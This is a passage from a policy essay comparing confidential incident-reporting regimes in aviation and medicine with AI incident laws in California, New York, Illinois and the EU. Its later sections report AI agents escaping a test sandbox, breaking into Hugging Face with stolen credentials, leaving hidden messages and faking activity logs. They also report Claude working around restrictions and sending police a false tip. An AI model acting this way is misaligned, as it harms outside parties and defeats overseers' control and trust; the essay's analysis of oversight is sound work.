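The act has no penalty waiver, so a medical board that learns of the overdose elsewhere can still discipline the nurse. ASRS offers a waiver but no general privilege, since the rule against using its reports binds only the FAA. It has little need for a privilege, because once NASA has removed the names from its reports, a lawyer cannot obtain a particular pilot's. ASRS also gives the public more detail. Its database includes pilots' accounts in their own words, while the hospital's analysis of the two vials reaches outsiders, if at all, as part of aggregate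 figures.

### A duty to report in European aviation

Neither American system requires anyone to report. Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness* notes that the United States has no compulsory scheme like the one in EU Regulation 376/2014, and that ASRS partly fills the gap. Since November 2015, the regulation has required pilots, controllers, engineers and other aviation staff to tell their employer or the national authority within 72 hours about events that may pose a significant risk to safety. An employer that receives a report has another 72 hours to pass it on.

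The duty comes with protections. Authorities must keep personal details out of their databases and may use the information only for safety. If a state learns of an unintentional violation only because someone reported it, it must not bring proceedings over it, though national criminal law still applies. Employers may not punish staff for what they report. Staff lose these protections for wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

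The regulation also sets deadlines for the companies that receive reports. If a company identifies an actual or potential risk, it must send the authority its preliminary analysis within 30 days and, in principle, its final results within three months. A similar deadline might have prompted Pennsylvania's Judicial Conduct Board to act on the anonymous letter of 2006. The public still cannot see whether a particular company meets its deadlines, because the safety reviews that member states publish contain only aggregated, anonymised information.

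Reynard thought that mandatory systems might gather more data, but that people who wanted to solve a problem would write fuller accounts than people who had to fill in a form. He gave no figures. The European approach risks some thin reports in order to hear from people who would never have volunteered.

### What happened to the number of reports

Denmark changed its law before the EU regulation existed. In 2000 the head of the Danish air traffic controllers' association said on national television that controllers were not reporting when aircraft came too close together, because they feared punishment and exposure. Parliament responded in 2001 with a law that made reporting compulsory, kept the reports confidential and made breaching that confidentiality an offence. Anyone who reported within 72 hours was exempt from penalties, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage or substance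 abuse.

Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, received 15 reports in the year before the new system and 980 in the first year under it. Controllers' performance cannot have worsened enough in a year to explain a 65-fold increase, so most of these events must previously have gone unreported. The law introduced a duty to report, confidentiality and a penalty waiver at the same time. Denmark's experience is therefore strong evidence that the combination works, but it shows little about what confidentiality would have achieved alone.

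The ASRS model has also failed. The Federal Railroad Administration created a similar system for American railways, again with NASA as the recipient, but confidentiality and a trusted recipient were not enough to persuade most companies to take part. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 joined, and that some of them later left because they thought the system was ineffective. Railway workers could use it only if their employer had signed up, whereas pilots can file with ASRS without their airline's agreement.

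Much of the evidence from medicine comes from surveys. In one that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from discovery, the process by which lawyers obtain an opponent's documents. Like the Californian pupils who heard a doctor promise confidentiality, the physicians were predicting their own behaviour. Wei and Heim also found that some people still fear reprisals even when they can report anonymously.

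### Why more reports do not mean more safety

ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39 percent, after the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. By 2023 the total had returned to 106,087. Neither the fall nor the recovery is much evidence that individual flights became safer or more dangerous.

The same ambiguity arises in ordinary years. American charter operators have programmes in which staff report to their own company and the FAA limits the penalties. According to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation thought this might reflect better weather, lighter traffic or safer flying, but conceded that people might simply be reporting less. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, the foundation treats the year's decline as an encouraging sign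 and promises to watch for "Reporting Fatigue". NASA presents the rising number of reports it receives as a sign of success. Both could be right, but the number of reports isn't enough to tell.

The foundation's members filed 2,079 reports in 2025 about 1,458 events, because several people often described the same one. The events people choose to report also aren't representative of all those that occur. NASA says this about ASRS and complains that people sometimes treat its data as a representative sample anyway.

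A better measure is what changed because of the reports. In the program's first three months, NASA sent 130 alert bulletins and received 108 replies. In 51 of these, the FAA or another recipient had taken new action or promised to. In another 19, a solution was already under way, and in 27 the recipient said that the information was wrong or insufficient or that no action was necessary. The recipients were still investigating the remaining 11 or could not deal with them. The reports therefore led to repairs, but these figures don't show how many crashes the repairs prevented.

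Reynard admitted that nobody can document an accident that did not happen, but thought it reasonable to assert that ASRS had saved lives. Eisenbraun reports that when an advisory committee asked in 1979 whether the system had improved safety, aviation organisations described significant benefits, while the FAA's answers were largely negative. Both sides had an interest in the answer because they were fighting over the penalty waiver at the time.

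In Wei and Heim's review, the strongest evidence that reporting reduces harm comes from a system designed for accountability. American states that required companies to report data breaches to their attorney general had about 10 percent fewer consumer complaints of identity theft. Companies may have improved their security because they knew a law enforcement official would hear about a breach.

### Evidence of under-reporting

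When ASRS began, the FAA could ask NASA whether anyone had reported a particular incident, to find out whether the waiver applied. It asked 169 times in the first three months, and NASA had a report on file in only 16 cases. Billings and colleagues took this as reassurance that the waiver was hardly interfering with enforcement. It also means that nobody had reported about 90 percent of the incidents the FAA asked about, despite a promise of confidentiality and a broad waiver. The system was new, and some pilots may not have heard of it or realised that they had broken a rule. But the FAA could ask only about incidents it had detected, and pilots had less reason to report the ones it had not.

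In 2012 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services compared patients' records with hospitals' internal reporting systems and estimated that staff had reported only 14 percent of the events that harmed patients. In most of the unreported cases, staff had not thought they should report the event. Promising confidentiality does not lead nurses to report infections they regard as normal complications.

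Reporting can be far more complete when several people could notice the same incident. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. At least ten other sources of reports supplement the main one, and a bird that hits an aircraft may leave a dent that a mechanic will find.

### A simple decision rule

Suppose a person is deciding whether to report an event. Let R be the harm to them from reporting it, p the chance that someone discovers the event if they hide it, and H the harm to them if that happens. Reporting brings harm R for certain, while hiding brings harm pH on average, so a person who considers only these harms reports when R < pH.

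Suppose a company would lose 10 units by reporting an incident, 5 from bad publicity and 5 from penalties. If it hides the incident, it has a 20 percent chance of being discovered and losing 30. The average loss from hiding is 0.2 × 30 = 6, which is less than 10, so the company doesn't report. If confidentiality prevented the bad publicity, the company would lose only 5 by reporting, so it would report.

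| Policy | R | p | H | pH | The company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 0.2 | 30 | 6 | Hide |
| Confidentiality removes the publicity | 5 | 0.2 | 30 | 6 | Report |
| A waiver removes the penalties | 5 | 0.2 | 30 | 6 | Report |
| Inspections double the chance of discovery | 10 | 0.4 | 30 | 12 | Report |
| A new fine doubles the cost of discovery | 10 | 0.2 | 60 | 12 | Report |
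| Confidentiality, but discovery is rarer | 5 | 0.1 | 30 | 3 | Hide |

Confidentiality is one of several ways to obtain an incident report from a company. If inspections or a larger fine for concealment would also work, the public could have both the report and the company's name. Anyone who favours confidentiality has to explain why these alternatives would fail or be too expensive.

The last row shows that confidentiality leads a company to report only if there is also some chance of discovery. When H is 30, a company that still faces penalties of 5 will report only if that chance is above one in six. Pilots often face a higher chance than that because controllers can see many of their mistakes on radar, a point that a reader, Justin Flores, raised in response to Accascina's article. A regulator that removed both the publicity and the penalties would bring R close to zero, and even a small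 chance of discovery would then be enough. ASRS nearly does this for inadvertent violations.

Confidentiality may also reduce R by less than promised. Suppose a lawsuit or leak still has a one-in-five chance of making a confidentially reported incident public. The expected cost of publicity is then 0.2 × 5 = 1, which raises R from 5 to 6. R now equals pH, so the company no longer has a reason to report. The company must estimate these numbers in advance, so its decision depends on whether it believes the promise of confidentiality. Pilots didn't believe the FAA when it offered them a low R in 1975.

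The rule leaves out motives other than self-protection. According to AOPA, about 42 percent of ASRS reports have nothing to do with a violation. Those reporters filled out the form even though they had no penalty to avoid, presumably because they wanted someone to fix the problem. This is why Reynard put so much effort into feedback. He had analysts add personal notes to the returned strips where they could, and believed that most people would stop reporting if they saw no results. The rule also depends on the reporter recognising an incident, which the hospital staff in the inspector general's study often did not.

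It also treats a company as one person. The engineer who knows about a failure may want to report it, while the executive who would answer for the publicity does not. It counts any report as a success, although a company could satisfy a legal duty to report with two vague sentences.

Each policy can also change behaviour before an incident happens. A waiver reduces the penalty for mistakes and might encourage carelessness, which is one justification for excluding deliberate violations and recent offenders. Higher fines for concealment could encourage companies to hide incidents better. Wei and Heim cite research finding that firms may intentionally keep less documentation if they fear it will appear in a lawsuit. In the rule's terms, increasing H could then reduce p, so pH might hardly rise.

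### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim looked for lessons in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They conclude that a reporting system can in theory serve both learning and accountability, but that few do in practice. Learning depends on people voluntarily reporting their mistakes, and the prospect of a fine deters them. They suggest that a government that wants both may need separate systems, as American aviation has for near misses and accidents.

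In the nine industries, regulators usually run the compulsory systems, which mostly cover serious harm, while agencies without enforcement powers tend to run the voluntary ones. Wei and Heim think a compulsory system could ask for a short initial report soon after a serious event and let the company add details as it investigates. For near misses, they favour voluntary reporting without punishment. They would also let users, victims and employees report, since each may know about events the others missed. Eight of the nine industries have independent databases in addition to official or other systems.

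Requiring companies to report can produce a lot of information. By one estimate, manufacturers submit, under a legal duty, 90 percent of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's main database. But companies exploit unclear rules. Carmakers told regulators that faults were not safety defects, and in one case later issued a recall for the same faults. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also stolen the encryption key. When states closed this loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by about 13 percent.

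Wei and Heim distinguish between individuals' and companies' need for secrecy. An employee who fears dismissal may need anonymity or confidentiality before reporting anything. Most compulsory systems for companies are open or confidential, not anonymous. Wei and Heim found little research on whether the level of secrecy affects what companies disclose. They accept that companies may need legal protection in a system meant for learning, but are unsure whether the FAA's voluntary programmes suit AI.

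Their method is biased towards success because they chose industries with well-established reporting systems, which excluded any industry that had tried confidential reporting and given up. They also did not weigh the benefits of reporting against its costs, so the case studies are a more reliable guide to designing a reporting system than to deciding whether to create one.

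## What AI incident rules disclose and withhold

California requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report certain serious incidents, and it exempts the reports from its public records law. Secrecy has a different role here than in aviation. American pilots can choose whether to tell NASA about a near miss, so the system has to offer them something in return. A California developer that hides a reportable incident breaks the law, and would do so even if the state posted every report online.

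### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. This threshold does not measure capability, so a very capable model falls below it if its developer trained it efficiently enough. The act encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

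A "critical safety incident" is any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The act defines such a risk as a foreseeable one that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.
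- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth event can happen without injury or damage. Late amendments to the bill limited some of the categories to cases of actual harm, according to the California State Assembly, which called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

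Almost all near misses therefore go unreported. In the clinic example, SB 53 requires no report if the receptionist restores the calendar from a backup. If the patient misses a treatment and becomes seriously ill, the state might receive a report, but only if the agent ran on a frontier model and the deletion amounted to a "loss of control", which the act does not define. The duty to report falls on the model's developer, which may never find out what happened. A company that only built a calendar agent on someone else's model has no duty under the act.

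A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the state must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report when it learns more, but the act, unlike the European aviation rules, sets no deadline for a fuller account.

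The office must review every report from a developer and may review reports from members of the public. The act does not require the office to investigate or to tell anyone what it concluded. The office and the attorney general may pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but they must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security.

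Incident reports are exempt from disclosure under the California Public Records Act. The exemption also covers whistleblower reports from employees and the summaries that large developers send the office, normally every three months, about catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. Access to the summaries is further restricted to staff with a specific need to know.

California's act gives AI incident reports weaker protection than reports from pilots or hospitals receive. A company that reports an incident gets only part of one of the seven protections a legislature might grant. The office can refuse to release a report, but the act contains no general ban on describing an incident in public. The act also creates no evidentiary privilege or penalty waiver, so the attorney general can use a report against the company that sent it.

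A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The act counts a developer as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, so a single penalty would be less than 0.2 percent of that revenue. In the earlier decision rule, the fine adds little to H, the developer's loss if it is caught hiding an incident, and the scandal would probably add more.

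Confidentiality could still improve the reports. A company has to judge for itself whether a model's behaviour demonstrated a "materially increased" risk, and then decide how much to write. If it expects only officials to read the report, it may include doubtful cases and explain them properly. Nobody has tested this on AI developers. The argument is also narrower than the one for confidentiality in aviation, because it concerns borderline cases and the level of detail. The factors officials must consider under the act suggest that legislators were thinking mostly about trade secrets and security.

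In its findings, the Legislature calls for mandatory reporting so that "the government and the public" have timely and accurate information. The public receives an annual summary, which the office must send to the Legislature and the governor beginning on January 1, 2027. The summary must give anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents the office has reviewed and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

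Few companies train models above California's threshold, and the act covers only the most serious events, so the first summary might describe one incident or none. With so few incidents, any detail could reveal who was involved, as it could in juvenile court figures from a small county. A summary without detail would give the public only the number of incidents.

SB 53 treats a developer's published safety documents differently from incident reports. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, and must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. Readers can therefore see that something is missing from these documents, whereas the public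 does not learn that there is an incident report to request.

California may soon expand its incident reporting duty. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November 18 announcement by the Governor of California, recommends that the state broaden incident reporting, set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. The recommendations have not changed the act. None of those listed in the announcement would open incident reports to the public, so the state could receive far more information without its residents learning much more than they do now.

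The office also has to decide how to triage the incident information it receives. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), lists this among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. It describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy, while trusting companies to manage those risks and letting government bodies check their claims. On this account, officials are the main readers of incident reports. Outsiders have to rely on those officials to notice a pattern and act on it, as they relied on Pennsylvania's Judicial Conduct Board.

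### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it aligned some key definitions with California's. The text of that version, the New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, defines a critical safety incident with the same four parts as California's SB 53.

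New York requires reports much sooner. Under the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the section of the act on incidents, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of deciding that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Without the second condition, a company could postpone the deadline by postponing its decision. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

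In New York, reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, even if the office passes them to another part of government. The office must consider sending them to the attorney general. Its first annual report is due from January 1, 2028, a year after the AI law takes effect, and will give anonymised totals like California's.

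A large developer that fails to report an incident violates New York's RAISE Act, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A person harmed in the incident cannot sue under the act, though the act doesn't affect other legal remedies. On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers have until January 1 to register with the state.

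Both states let their offices accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead of the state's rule, if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. In New York, a developer that takes this route must still send the state a copy of each report. California's SB 53 has no such requirement, so the state could be left unaware of the incidents. This difference is theoretical for now, because the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the federal government has actively opposed the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI.

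Illinois, which opened the first juvenile court, was the third state to pass such a law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026, and that the act was the first to require independent safety audits of frontier models. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Before the signing, MS Law Group wrote in *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* that it expected most of the operational duties to begin by 2028.

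Developers in Illinois must report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. They have 72 hours to report, or 24 in the most urgent cases. Reporting to two offices is a modest safeguard against one of them ignoring a report, since each could ask the other what it had done. The public will wait longer for published information about incidents than in the other states. The two offices must publish their first annual report on incidents by January 1, 2029, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

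The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation, supports the basic approach of all three laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable argument for requiring companies to disclose what they know before the state tells them what to do. But it applies more naturally to the safety frameworks, which anyone can read and compare with a company's conduct, than to the incident reports, which only a few officials see.

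State officials who receive confidential incident reports might not share them with each other. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange these reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. A second state might notice something the first one missed, but the public would see no more than it does now.

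### The European rules

The European Union has two sets of incident rules. Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. A provider must report a "serious incident" to the authorities of the country where it happened. The act counts an incident as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
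- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This list covers much more than California's. A hiring system that unlawfully rejected older applicants could cause a serious incident without any loss of control. Providers generally have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, but only 10 days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. They may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

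Article 73 depends on the rules that define high-risk systems, and the act originally scheduled both for August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027 for the uses the act lists and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Article 73 would have little to apply to until those rules take effect.

Large general-purpose models come under a different part of the act. Since August 2, 2025, providers of models that pose "systemic risk" have had to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate, without undue delay. The Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a disruption of critical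 infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that.

The updates are the code's main advantage over SB 53, because a first report written within days of a failure will often be wrong about the cause. But the reports again go to officials. The AI Act requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive, and it does not require them to publish incident reports. Companies must report incidents whether or not they sign the voluntary code, so the EU is also keeping secret reports that companies are required to file.

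### Crash reports with the company's name

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has taken a more open approach to AI in cars. Since 2021, its standing order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and certain driver-assistance systems. Under amendments from June 2025, they must report the most serious crashes within five days. Less serious crashes of self-driving vehicles go into a monthly report.

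NHTSA publishes the reports as a spreadsheet that anyone can download. Each row gives the company, the vehicle, the place and month of the crash, and the injuries. A resident of Phoenix can count the crashes one robotaxi company has reported in the city, and a journalist can ask that company about a particular crash.

Companies may ask the agency to withhold three things as confidential business information: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Tesla has often asked it to withhold the written accounts. For those crashes, the spreadsheet shows that a Tesla hit something but not how. An ASRS report, by contrast, describes the pilot's error and leaves out the employer's name.

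The spreadsheet is easy to misread because it does not give the distance driven. A company whose cars drive ten times as far as another's will probably have more crashes even if it is safer. Companies also differ in how well they detect crashes. A company whose cars constantly send it data will learn of collisions that another would never hear about. Critics of public reporting could reasonably say that it punishes the company with the best sensors.

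Still, companies have filed public crash reports for years because the order requires them to, which is evidence against the idea that a company will report only if the government conceals its name. These companies may comply more readily than an AI developer would, since other drivers, passengers and the police usually see a crash, so the comparison is weakest for AI failures that leave no trace outside the company.

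| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Recipient | What the public receives | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life or of serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Anonymised annual totals, from January 2027 | January 1, 2026 |
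| New York, RAISE Act | The same four kinds | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Anonymised annual totals, from January 2028 | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours in the most urgent cases | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Annual report, from January 2029 | January 1, 2027, with most duties expected by 2028 |
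| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 15 days; ten for a death; two for critical infrastructure | Authorities of the country where the incident happened | No required publication of reports | Originally August 2, 2026; the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules to 2027 and 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | No required publication of reports | Underlying duty since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
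| NHTSA standing order | Crashes involving automated driving and certain driver-assistance systems | Five days for serious crashes; monthly for less serious ones | NHTSA | Individual reports with the company's name, some with redactions | In force since 2021; current deadlines date from 2025 |

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), an American draft from August 2026, sets deadlines for disclosure but does not include a safe harbour, a promise that a company will not suffer legally for what it discloses. In the decision rule, a deadline without a safe harbour leaves R, what a company loses by reporting, unchanged. The US House of Representatives' defence bill for fiscal 2027, by contrast, includes a proposal for protected disclosures. A developer cannot rely on either proposal for protection unless it becomes law.

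### The intrusion into Hugging Face

California's AI law, SB 53, did not apply to its first big test, which came in July 2026. On July 16, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into its systems and carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports both announcements.

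OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, and had turned off the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It kept them in a sandbox, an isolated set of computers whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to move from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials.

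Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI connected it to the test. Outsiders learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face and learned who had caused it from OpenAI. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity earlier, in May. Nobody outside the company knows how much sooner it could have spoken up or stopped the test.

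At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. It clearly did not fall under three of the four categories, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was far from catastrophic.

The fourth category, which covers some deception of a developer, is harder to rule out. KQED leaves it out, describing the law as covering only incidents that injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. An inquiry by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. SB 53 excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking rather than deception of OpenAI, so the exclusion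 may not apply.

The state could still have been right, because the deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the act counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. But METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did not publish their findings until late August, after Snow had testified. A spokesperson for his office later told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it leaves unclear how the office interprets the fourth category. The intrusion need not appear in the annual summary due in January 2027 if the office does not count it as a critical safety incident.

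New York's faster deadline would have made no difference, because its act uses the same definition. The EU code may fit better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches, and OpenAI has signed it. If OpenAI did send the AI Office a report, the public would not necessarily know. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg only that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

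KQED notes that California requires companies to disclose certain data breaches they suffer. No equivalent law requires an AI developer to tell the public that its model carried out the breach. A victim such as Hugging Face may therefore have to disclose a breach even though the company whose model attacked it does not.

Publicity about the incident had effects that a sealed report might not have had. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation. OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Anthropic and Meta disclosed other cases of their agents gaining access to outside organisations' systems, none of which SB 53 covered either. A confidential report could also have reached the attorney general, but other companies and Hugging Face's customers would not have read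 it.

Reuters later connected OpenAI to a May incident that the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website. Reporters found the incident because the agents had acted on a public site. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the chance of discovery (p in the decision rule) would have been close to zero unless an employee talked.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Outsiders can't easily check, because the reports are exempt from the records law. If the state has received no reports, there may have been no critical incidents, or companies may have ignored the law. A resident who asks for the reports gets the same refusal in either case.

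### Claude on real websites

On October 9, 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

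In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so the police had no particular reason to ask where it came from. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

Anthropic identified these incidents itself, and most people learned of them only when it published its account. None of the four categories in SB 53 obviously applies. The false tip injured nobody, and it deceived the police, whereas the act concerns models that deceive their developer. Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller models, so this one may have been trained with too little computing power to count as a frontier model.

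The disclosure is some evidence that a company will admit embarrassing incidents without a duty to report or a promise of secrecy. But Anthropic had motives that another developer might lack. It presents itself as unusually careful about safety, and after the summer's news it could expect journalists to look for similar cases. Since it had told the Philadelphia police, it could no longer control whether the story came out. It also chose what to investigate and how to describe the results, and outsiders have no official record to compare with its claim that the impact was minimal.

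A confidential report within 72 hours would have served the police better than a public one after two months, because they needed to learn quickly that the tip was false, whether or not the public knew. But neither a deadline nor a promise of confidentiality would have helped Anthropic notice the incident in the first place.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face intrusion comes from investigators OpenAI chose to let in. SB 53 does not require developers to let in outside auditors, although SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual audits.

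According to Mission Local, OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research to examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, which left out the warning signs in May. The two groups also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report could therefore cover in detail what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI's managers should have stopped them. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised the work but said it "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures".

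A juvenile court that published a full account of the child's conduct but nothing about the judge's would have left the public in a similar position. The excluded questions are the ones that matter for public accountability, because OpenAI's managers, unlike the agents, can answer for their decisions. A company would understandably want to limit disclosure this way while the attorney general is investigating it.

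Since then, two developers have given evaluators a more permanent role. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

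OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently. OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An embedded evaluator can find things that no incident report would contain, because it does not have to wait for the company to recognise an incident. It might have asked about the irregular activity in May while that activity was still going on. But an embedded evaluator has less power than a bank examiner. An examiner works for a regulator that can punish the bank, and the bank cannot send the examiner away, whereas METR's staff are inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited them.

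Limits on the scope of an evaluator's inquiry are a bigger problem than redactions. Readers can usually see that a passage is missing, and the evaluator can object publicly if the company removes too much. But readers cannot see which questions the evaluator agreed not to ask unless the evaluator discloses them. METR and Redwood disclosed the limits on their inquiry, which let critics such as Calvin say what was missing. Delaying even an unredacted report can do harm if other developers are running the same kind of test in the meantime.

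Illinois will require companies to admit an auditor. The state's emergency management agency will receive the audit reports, according to Carahsoft. In California and New York, developers can still decide whether outsiders see anything beyond the documents they have to publish.

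## Where the comparison holds, where it fails and what rules it supports

Reformers closed juvenile files so that a theft at thirteen would not count against a person in job applications for the next fifty years. This reason does not apply to companies, since they do not mature as children do, and their customers have a fair claim to know how they behave. If one supplier's AI agents keep deleting calendars, a clinic choosing between suppliers ought to be able to find out, and the risk of losing the contract gives the supplier a reason to fix the fault.

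The company's engineers have a better claim than the company to the kind of protection juvenile courts give children. An engineer who left a test network open could find that mistake at the top of any online search for their name. But a law can protect engineers without protecting their employer. For example, the US government's spreadsheet of self-driving crashes lists the company but not the programmers.

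The purpose of secrecy also differs. A sealed file spares a child some stigma even if the child never speaks in court, so a state can justify it as a kindness whether or not it reduces crime. Confidentiality for companies is worthwhile only if it produces reports that would not otherwise exist or makes reports more complete. If a developer would have reported the same facts anyway, the public loses access to them and no new information is gained.

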